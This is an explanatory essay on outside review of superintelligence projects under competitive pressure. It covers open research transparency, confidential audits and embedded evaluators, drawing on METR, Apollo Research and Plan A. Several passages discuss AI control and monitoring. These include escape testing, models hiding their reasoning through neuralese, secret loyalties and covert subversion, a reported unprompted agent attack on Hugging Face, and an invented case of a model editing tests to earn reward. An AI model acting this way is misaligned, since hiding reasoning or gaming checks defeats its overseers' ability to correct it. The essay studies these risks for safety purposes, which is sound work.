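# Outside review of a superintelligence project when a rival may get there first

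## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying. Any project that came close would have to decide whether to let outsiders check its work before it took the next step. Outside review is any check of a project's safety by people who do not answer to the project. It is useful because the people who made a design are badly placed to notice what they overlooked. But it also takes time and may leak the design.

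Suppose a team has finished a design that it believes is safe, and a proper outside review would take six months. The team has reason to think that a rival, meaning a competing project that could reach superintelligence first, is four months behind and less careful. If the team skips the review and runs a design with a flaw that nobody inside noticed, it causes the disaster it set out to prevent. If it waits for the review, the rival may overtake it and run something worse.

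How those risks compare depends on things the team mostly cannot observe. It does not know whether reviewers would find the flaw. It has only a rough idea of its lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival), and it may also misjudge how careless that rival is. A team eager to proceed will easily believe that its rival is close and reckless, and the rival may well believe the same of the team.

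Safety in this debate mostly means alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. An unverified design is a system or training plan whose safety its developers believe in but no outsider has checked. Such a design may be safe, but outsiders have no grounds to think so. Developers can supply those grounds by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given step is acceptably safe.

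### Kinds of outside review

Forms of review differ mainly in who sees the evidence. In open verification, the project publishes its evidence so anyone competent can check it. In confidential review, chosen evaluators see private evidence and publish their conclusions.

| Form of review | What the reviewers see | What everyone else sees, rivals included |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | The argument, selected results, sometimes code | The same |
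| Critique of a company's own risk report | The report, plus anything the company adds | The public version of the report and the critique |
| Confidential audit | Internal data, staff interviews, results from unreleased models | The conclusions, and such evidence as the company clears |
| Full publication | The method, code, data, trained model and safety evidence | The same |

An academic paper lets any specialist check the method for mistakes, but it does not let them examine the system that a company runs, and the authors choose which results to include. A risk report at least concerns a particular company's models. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risks, reviewed the section on AI research in a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had issued that February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things,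 it found that a survey of model use that Anthropic relied on was weak evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Later that year Anthropic gave METR much closer access, in a good example of a confidential audit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, recounts that over 11 weeks METR's researchers examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November without most of the evidence it had found most informative, which was removed at Anthropic's request. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended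 on it. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the full evidence could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster."

Readers of that assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would if the study were fully published. An embedded evaluator has still more access, close to an employee's, and works inside the company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for broader review, which would assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time and combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

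Full publication removes the need for trust but gives the rival everything the reviewers get. Open verification may not require full publication, because a project could in principle publish enough evidence to show that its system is safe while withholding enough to prevent copying. It is not settled how much evidence that would take, or whether withholding the rest would protect anything.

### Where review could hold a project back

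A review can constrain a project only if developers wait for it before taking some step. That step could be a training run (the process in which computers produce a model from data), internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it), or public release. Before a training run there is no system to test, so reviewers can examine only the planned method, the computing power it requires, and the conditions under which the developers would stop.

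Outside testing often comes just before release. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ahead of its launch in November 2025. For a superintelligence project, that may be too late. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the faster research that METR found at Anthropic came from models the company had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A flawed model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company can affect its successor before any customer uses it. A review that holds up only the public launch would not prevent this. A review of the training plan would come early enough, but reviewers would have the least evidence at that stage.

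### How the question arose

People were arguing about this long before any machine could do AI research. By 2003 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published guidelines for "Friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned AI. SIAI predicted in them that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin called this neglect of politics a fundamental error.

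Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied on a mailing list that the disagreement depended on how quickly AI would advance. Some people expected a gradual or "soft" takeoff, in which true AI arrives by degrees. Others expected a sudden or "hard" takeoff, in which a radical insight lets a particular system improve itself very quickly. Goertzel wrote that regulation and careful peer review were "potentially relevant" in a gradual takeoff. A sudden one did not offer the same safeguards, though he did not say review would be useless. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff himself, which he did not find very reassuring. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) includes a reply that quotes him.

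Recursive self-improvement would drive a sudden takeoff. AI systems would do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which would then do better research. Reviewers work at human speed because they have to ask questions, wait for answers and argue about what the answers mean. If a system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a review that began when the ability appeared would end too late. In that case, review could help only if it came before the system first ran.

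People disagree about whether to expect such a jump. A commenter in the discussion *Why AI may not foom* restated Yudkowsky's case as the claim that nothing guarantees self-improvement will be slow enough for humans to react. An objection in the same discussion is that no general procedure can find the most efficient program for a problem, so gains from better software must run out and leave the system dependent on better hardware. This argument establishes some limit but does not show that the limit is low, and a system could become dangerous well before reaching it.

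Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and anything like superintelligence, long enough for the public to react and for regulators to act. He also addressed the objection that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an unsafe one win. He answered that outlaw projects would be slowed too, because they would have to hide their computers and staff, while cooperating projects could draw on the resources of governments and large corporations. This argument works against a clandestine group but is much weaker against a wealthy company or a state that operates openly under laxer rules, and Hibbard admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem."

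Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. Three days later, Hibbard sketched a plan in which the state would run its own safe AI project and might license others. Licensed projects would have inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them. He wanted the inspectors to enforce a rule that powerful learning machines start with human happiness as their only reinforcement value. That rule was far more speculative than the means he proposed for enforcing it.

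In a later essay, *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard argued that the institute implicitly planned to develop AI before any other group, and that it could hardly expect to beat Google, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a related objection in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky's strategy was to find an extremely robust solution to the safety problem before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that a team without a concrete design would miss important safety problems, and that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful system, so a team that solved safety before building would probably not finish first.

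Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave the best-known reply. He wrote that there is no point in getting there faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Beating other projects matters only if you can deliver something better than they would. In a separate reply to Legg, Yudkowsky denied that safety was a part one could add to an otherwise finished AI, and said that researchers who watched their rivals would fail to see what solving the problem required.

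Legg was not persuaded. He said that if somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would prefer one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Nesov conceded more than his first reply suggests. He wrote that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success should go ahead if the alternative was a 99.9% chance of doom. He later added that he meant "know" seriously, and that a vague hope of success did not qualify. Yudkowsky praised Nesov's reply, and two other readers said they had taken Nesov's comment for Yudkowsky's.

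After that concession the two men were no longer far apart in principle. Both would run an imperfect design if the alternative were bad enough, and they still had to estimate how good their own plan was and how bad the rival's was. A commenter called Yvain described the problem as finding the point at which going full speed ahead has a better expected result than more safety research. Carl Shulman, also in the comments, wrote that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless competitor was not mistaken reasoning in itself, but that it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. A team's belief in its own design is a poor substitute for the knowledge that Nesov required, and outside reviewers with no stake in finishing first might supply some of that knowledge.

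### Why the question is now practical

Developers now report that AI systems do a growing share of their research. Anthropic says Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while humans supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured this using its own models. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and other documents, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation.

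METR's assessment is an outside estimate, but it rests on Anthropic's data. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is a reason to be careful with self-reports, because the models were not improving 12 times as fast.

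Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data on automation of AI R&D, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real automation or show whether it speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that extreme scenarios of self-improvement may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

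All of this falls short of the hard takeoff in the 2003 argument. METR cautioned that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. A doubling of pace over a year also leaves time for an audit, though how much is less clear. Luisa Rodriguez observes in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, each round leaves less time to verify the new model before it is put to work. METR's 11 weeks were already longer than the average gap between the three internal models that Anthropic finished from July to October.

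Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That is a large assumption, though METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the same period. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier pace. The company has told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On present evidence, Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff looks like a better description than either of the pure cases. Such a takeoff would make review awkward, because it would be slow enough for outsiders to do useful work but fast enough for each month of review to matter to the project.

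People who accept that the dilemma is real have given four main answers. The first is to open the research so that anyone competent can look for flaws. The second is to let independent evaluators see the private evidence under confidentiality and publish their conclusions. The third is for the most careful project to move fast and in secret, which some favor because they fear a less careful winner more than an undetected mistake. The fourth is to refuse to run an unverified design, whoever is ahead.

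## The case for opening the research to everyone

The most detailed case for open verification is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of." Under Plan A, companies would make almost all of their AI research public as they did it, which goes further than "forcing more transparency from AI labs," as Axios' *First look* (2026) described the measure.

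The group calls this total research transparency. As the blog Planned Obsolescence summarizes it, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. But customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay private. The model weights would also stay secured. These are the numbers that training produces, and a thief with the weights and enough computers could run the model. Even a company's own researchers could not look at them directly.

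### How the research would become public

Plan A separates the data centres that serve customers from those where companies develop new models. Companies would still own and run both. In the research centres, US and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its activity. Model weights, some training data and some training settings would go into a sealed database that no human could read. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into another database, which people on site could search. Outsiders could request anything in the searchable database, and a free public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the site.

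A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it harder to smuggle weights out, and an auction would decide whose requests went first. A terabyte would still take only about 12 days to send at that rate, so the cap alone would not protect a model of that size. It would also need the public archive, where somebody might notice an unexplained stream of data.

Besides reading the research, anyone could buy computing time inside a research centre, follow a training run in progress and experiment on half-trained models. If a university group doubted a company's claim that a certain training method made its models more honest, it could train one model with the method and one without it and compare the two, whereas today it would have to take the company's word.

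### From openness to agreed bans

Publishing research does not by itself stop anyone from continuing it, but it would give countries a basis for negotiation under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Countries would let each other see all the research, and if one disliked what another was doing, they would talk about it and "perhaps agree to ban it." The two governments would already have moved nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both could inspect.

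A company would then develop a new design and make a safety case for it. Academics, competing companies and other governments would examine the same evidence as the company's staff, rerun the experiments they doubt and publish their objections. The governments would decide what to allow. They might forbid an architecture, cap capabilities for a time, or accept some risk because the research seems worth it. Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else checked the results, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the interview in which he explains it.

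The plan relies most on public argument about the evidence. Officials who want technical advice about the newest models now have to get it from employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. Competing companies could audit each other, and each would have a reason to expose the others, but all of them would still be biased against industry-wide rules. If the evidence is public, nobody has to pick the right experts in advance. Judges could also tell whether a regulator was enforcing the rules or just punishing a company it disliked.

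The plan is weaker on how to handle two governments disagreeing about the same evidence. If the agreement breaks down, the plan lets each side destroy data centres built since the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that there is no procedure for settling disputes before that point, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." That objection seems fair, because reviewers who show that a design is dangerous still cannot make a government that wants it give it up.

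Openness might at least reduce the number of bans that governments need. Companies compete to find algorithms that others lack, and much of the reward disappears if everyone sees a new algorithm immediately. The main example is neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words that people can read. Many researchers would like models to keep reasoning in words so that people can monitor them, but every company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor does. If all research were open, companies could see that nobody else was working on it. A company that went ahead anyway would make its own model harder to monitor and would have to share any advantage immediately.

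Companies would lose their trade secrets, and supporters do not play down the loss. Planned Obsolescence calls the secrets "ludicrously valuable IP" that the policy would essentially wipe out. Plan A partly intends this, because the secrets are what companies race for. One commenter on the plan objected that being first to market can be profitable even if everyone copies the product later. Another commenter, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, noted that AI has advanced mostly because researchers gave their findings away. The best-known case is the paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. So openness could weaken the motive to look for better algorithms and still speed up the search, since everyone could build on everyone else's results. Plan A therefore needs its limits on the pace of research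 to hold, because transparency might not slow anyone down without them.

### What evaluators cannot ask

Some of the best evidence for openness comes from a Planned Obsolescence post by someone who does confidential review for a living. The writer is almost certainly Ajeya Cotra. Whoever wrote the post had just run METR's study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk as the study's leaders, and the blog's main writers are Cotra and Kelsey Piper.

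The study produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part, and any of them could withdraw at any time. METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question had to be obviously connected to misalignment. The evaluators therefore had to work out their argument about risk before seeing the evidence. They could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. They could not make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail," although they might have learned from the answer what else to ask. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

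Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. One employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how an AI might escape control there, and could not hint to his own manager how it was going. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had not thought of. Readers of the report could not always tell what was missing, because METR noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some supporting details were removed without a note.

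This is one evaluator's account of one study, though she is describing the limits of her own work and has little reason to exaggerate them. A company could fix some of these problems without publishing its research by letting a trusted evaluator ask anything, and METR's later access to data and staff at Anthropic partly achieved this. Confidential review seems less likely to fix the isolation, because evaluators who cannot discuss the evidence outside a small group will miss things that other people would have noticed.

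Cotra also argues that openness would make rules much easier to enforce. Many AI companies have said they do not intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the parts that people most need to see. Several companies have reported doing some of this training by accident. A regulation that defined "too much" for every case would be difficult to write. But if the training were public, researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive to do so, could object as soon as somebody broke the spirit of the promise.

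The same applies to secret loyalties, where a developer trains a model to serve the developer's interests while it appears to serve its users. This would matter a great deal if governments and armies came to depend on such models. Public training records would give investigators evidence to examine. But a developer could still hide a loyalty under Plan A, because some of the training data would be in the sealed database. If a loyalty came from that data, outsiders would have to find it by experimenting on the model.

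### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Kokotajlo had already argued for openness without assuming any treaty. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he described what he expected to happen by default if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce new capabilities, and he expected them to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use the AGI to build more powerful systems.

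A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the latest AIs were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously, and the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that this group believed to be aligned. He reasoned that some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Once AI systems are more capable than their overseers and have wide access, even one such failure could be catastrophic.

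Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because he expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. He changed his mind largely because he came to believe the race was happening anyway, with rivals going "pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about an AGI project even if the American public did not. He notes that Stalin knew more than Congress did about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress because they feared Congress might cut off the money. He had also hoped that good people would reach AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse that much power.

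The Manhattan Project shows that secrecy can shut out a project's overseers and still fail against spies. It is only one case, though, and it does not follow that spies will learn everything or learn it quickly. Kokotajlo offers little evidence that rivals will race equally hard whether or not they are told, and he says he is not confident in his new view. Even a rival that is already working as hard as it can would go faster if somebody gave it better methods.

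Under Kokotajlo's proposed compromise, a company would keep its code and weights from rivals but publish its best internal results once its models passed certain benchmark scores. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. He conceded that "the same tiny group of biased people" would make the decisions, and that bad actors would find some things out sooner. He thinks people exaggerate the second drawback, because arguments about safety do little to help a rival build anything.

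One commenter doubted that opening the research would spread power more widely. On this view, power belongs to whoever chooses the AI's goals, so a company that told the US president about its project would just hand that choice to the president. There is also no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes, so an informed public might still have no real say. The objection weakens Kokotajlo's claim about the concentration of power much more than his claim that a larger crowd would find more flaws.

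A company with a lead of a few months could adopt the compromise by itself, but if it adopted total research transparency alone, it would give the rival its design and get nothing back. Plan A proposes far more openness because it assumes the rival has to publish too.

### What rivals would learn

Even with a treaty, published research would help anyone who cheated. Plan A compares total research transparency with two more restrictive arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

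| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not the weights or some of the data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers who go home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |

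Openness would not leak everything, because some progress consists of things that do not spread easily, such as very large datasets. Filtered transparency leaks so much because researchers remember what they have learned. By these estimates, hiding the research from the public would protect only another 20% of it unless the researchers were also confined. The authors accept the extra leakage because they think bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. They also call the estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. The figures do not show how quickly anything would leak, which is a serious gap because an algorithm that reaches a rival two years late is much less useful to it than one it can read the same day.

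The hardest objection to answer is that some knowledge might be too dangerous to publish at all, because a government cannot take back what it has published. A commenter on the scenario argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on giant data centres would then no longer help. The commenter wanted limits on sharing AI research, and pointed to the strict controls on what nuclear weapons experts may disclose. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, though he was open to them if there was enough political will. Plan A tries to steer companies away from new algorithms and towards progress from more computing power. It accepts that if somebody found a new paradigm anyway, it would go straight to any covert project and nobody could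 undo that.

Cotra concedes that the United States would also have to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China, and that Plan A would probably shrink its advantage in computing power too. The AI Futures Project wants other countries to catch up because it fears what a single company or government could do with the best AI systems. That argument is unlikely to persuade officials who think an American lead keeps the world safe.

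*Plan A* predicts opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It also concedes that openness could discourage some safety research, since companies might avoid testing their models for misbehaviour if they could not keep embarrassing results private. It gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The day after the release, a post called *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledged "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies. Kokotajlo has since said that an alternative, Plan S, which would halt the development of new models, "might even be better than Plan A."

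Cotra thinks governments and companies will most likely settle for a more limited system of outside audits, and she describes METR's job as building the prototype. METR has continued that work, and by early November 2026 it had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. One of its employees had also spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. Cotra believes audits can get "really far," especially if evaluators work inside the companies, but that anything less than total research transparency will make it harder to know whether to trust the most powerful systems.

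## The case for confidential review by outsiders

Investors trust a company's accounts partly because an auditor has read the private records behind them and published an opinion, while keeping the records confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so that outsiders could check a project in depth without making its design public. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI models. These authors know the work well, but their organisations would also get more of it if companies adopted the proposal.

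Auditors, as the paper defines their job, would verify what a company claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying a claim means finding out whether a particular statement is true, for example that a training run used a certain amount of computing power. Evaluation is broader, and includes any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information," so testing a chatbot through its public website doesn't count as auditing the company, though it may find real faults.

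Auditors would look for misuse, theft, social harms such as addiction, and systems that behave in ways nobody intended. They would also examine the company as a whole, because a model might pass every test while the company guards it so badly that a spy could copy it, or while managers ignore staff who worry about its successor.

### Why not trust the company, or leave it to governments

Members of a close-knit team often overlook flaws in their own design and keep their doubts to themselves. Safety staff can also face pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that the launch can go ahead. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders would help with both problems because they bring different expertise and have no launch date to meet.

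A company that disclosed more would still decide what to disclose. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Governments could do the checking themselves, but according to the auditing proposal, they are unlikely to have enough technical expertise or staff to do it alone, or to adapt quickly enough. Government testers have still been useful. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before release. Under the proposal, governments would approve the standards of a body that would supervise private auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

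Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more than they do now, but they think some details should stay private because attackers could use them to break a model's safeguards. Other details mean little to readers who lack the expertise to interpret them.

### How sure an auditor can be

An auditor who accepts a company's figures can spot inconsistencies but may miss a lie. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much a reader has to take on trust.

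| Level | How the auditors work | Who should have it now |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company provides, and speak mainly about particular systems. This is the best of current practice | All developers of the most capable systems |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The leading developers, as a near-term goal |
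| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | They check most things directly. At AAL-4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | Nobody, because the methods do not exist yet |

At the higher levels, auditors need access to more kinds of evidence, such as the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of how the company made decisions, and interviews with staff. To limit leaks, a company could show its most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If no auditor may read certain material, the company could let an AI tool analyse it and report the result, but the auditors would need grounds to trust the tool.

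Today's auditors are therefore much better able to catch honest mistakes than determined deception. This is less of a problem for the team in the opening example, which sincerely believes in its flawed design and wants to know about any flaws, but it is a serious one for a rival who must decide whether to believe the team's audit and hold back in return.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026) made his admission in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while arguing for embedded evaluators. He was alarmed that AI systems were speeding up AI research and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, unprompted. He proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, not that they stop training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

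The first step in his plan is for each company to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts." Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

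Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervision shows that a commercial business can operate and keep its secrets under close outside oversight. But bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while the evaluators he describes would initially be there because the company let them in. He wants governments to require the same of other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since listed embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

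Evaluators who stay can also catch changes that an occasional audit could miss. Companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

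### From a claim to a decision

An evaluator embedded at an AI developer still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. It recommends that evaluators assess specific claims and report the results publicly.

Under this approach, the developer makes a claim about its system that evidence could disprove. Evaluators get the access they need to confirm or refute the claim, then publish their findings. The developer takes those findings into account before its next step. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes a similar cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release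 it.

A specific claim is useful to both the evaluator and the company. No evaluator can confirm that a model is "safe" in general, but everyone can see which evidence would prove or disprove a narrower claim. The company also has a principled reason to withhold secrets unrelated to that claim.

Apollo is now trying this at OpenAI, where it is placing a team of six for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess whether the following claims about "subversion", meaning covert work against the developer's intentions, are true:

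- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on each other. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would prove little, because nobody would have noticed any attempts to misbehave. Good behavior under testing is also more reassuring if nothing in the model's training rewarded bad behavior.

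The following illustration takes the claim about training through each stage. Its details are invented.

A company is training a model to write and run code. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic scorer rewards each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The company claims that no scorer ever rewarded the model for getting around a restriction. It also promises not to let the model run code on its internal systems unless that claim proves true.

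The evaluators ask for the scorers' code, a sample of recorded attempts, copies of the model saved at several points in training, and records of how staff responded to anything odd. They do not ask for the model's architecture, because this claim does not depend on it. In one set of tasks, they find that the model sometimes edited the file containing the tests instead of repairing the program, and the scorer gave it full marks. When they run the saved copies on new tasks, the later copies tamper with tests more often than the earlier ones. This refutes the claim and shows roughly when the tampering began.

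The evaluators explain in their public report that the claim was false for one set of tasks, how they established this, and what they could not check. The company keeps the tasks private. It repairs the scorer and retrains the model from a copy saved before the habit appeared. The evaluators repeat their tests before anyone lets the new version run code inside the company.

If the evaluators had found nothing, that would have been weaker evidence, because they read only a sample of the attempts and a model can learn a bad habit in a way that nobody thought to look for. The example also depends on the company's promise at the start about what a bad result would change. Without that promise, the company could have published the evaluators' report and carried on as before.

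### Why checking early saves time

Years before any company tried reviewing an AI during development, people were recommending it. In an online discussion about the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit, one participant trusted the institute to work unsupervised but wanted somebody to examine its AI before launch. Another replied that examining it during the work would probably be easier, faster and more thorough than examining it afterwards.

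The team in the opening example had a four-month lead and faced a six-month review. Suppose four months of the review would cover training data, scorers, company records and interviews, most of which are available before training ends. If evaluators do that part during training, the team waits only two months afterward and finishes the review two months ahead of its rival.

An early check can also make a flaw easier to fix. The company in the illustration lost only the training it had done since the saved copy. If the evaluators had arrived after the run, the company might have had to discard much more work, and its managers would have been under more pressure to explain the finding away. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards sooner.

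Apollo Research calls much of this work a training-run assessment. Evaluators examine the later stages of training, including the tasks, rewards, example data and partly trained models, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to sell or otherwise provide these assessments, so it has a stake in the idea, but its main argument for them is that tests of a finished model are a poor way to detect scheming.

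Review during development cannot remove the wait entirely. A model may gain new abilities near the end of training, and evaluators have to test the version the company will use. Late changes to the training method would also invalidate some of their earlier work. The two-month figure depends on a guess about how much of the review can happen early, and it assumes that answering evaluators' questions does not slow the training.

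The forum reply went further and opposed any pause to examine a finished project if people could examine it while it ran. That is a bad rule for a superintelligence, since a misaligned one might prevent anyone from correcting it, though the rule might be reasonable for software that its owners can always switch off. The case for early review does not depend on this rule, because a project can do most of the checking early and still delay launch until the rest is done.

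### The objection that chosen reviewers see too little

Supporters of openness doubt that a small group of reviewers will find everything a much larger group would. Evaluators also complain about their access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Giving reviewers access like that of employees would largely address that complaint.

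Confidential review would not end the isolation that Cotra described. Claim-based review also shares the weakness she noticed in METR's questionnaire. If evaluators see only what bears on the claims they were given, they may miss a danger that no claim covers. A company could reduce this risk by letting evaluators add claims and by inviting several teams that look for different things. OpenAI has signed up four organisations for its first round, each with its own focus.

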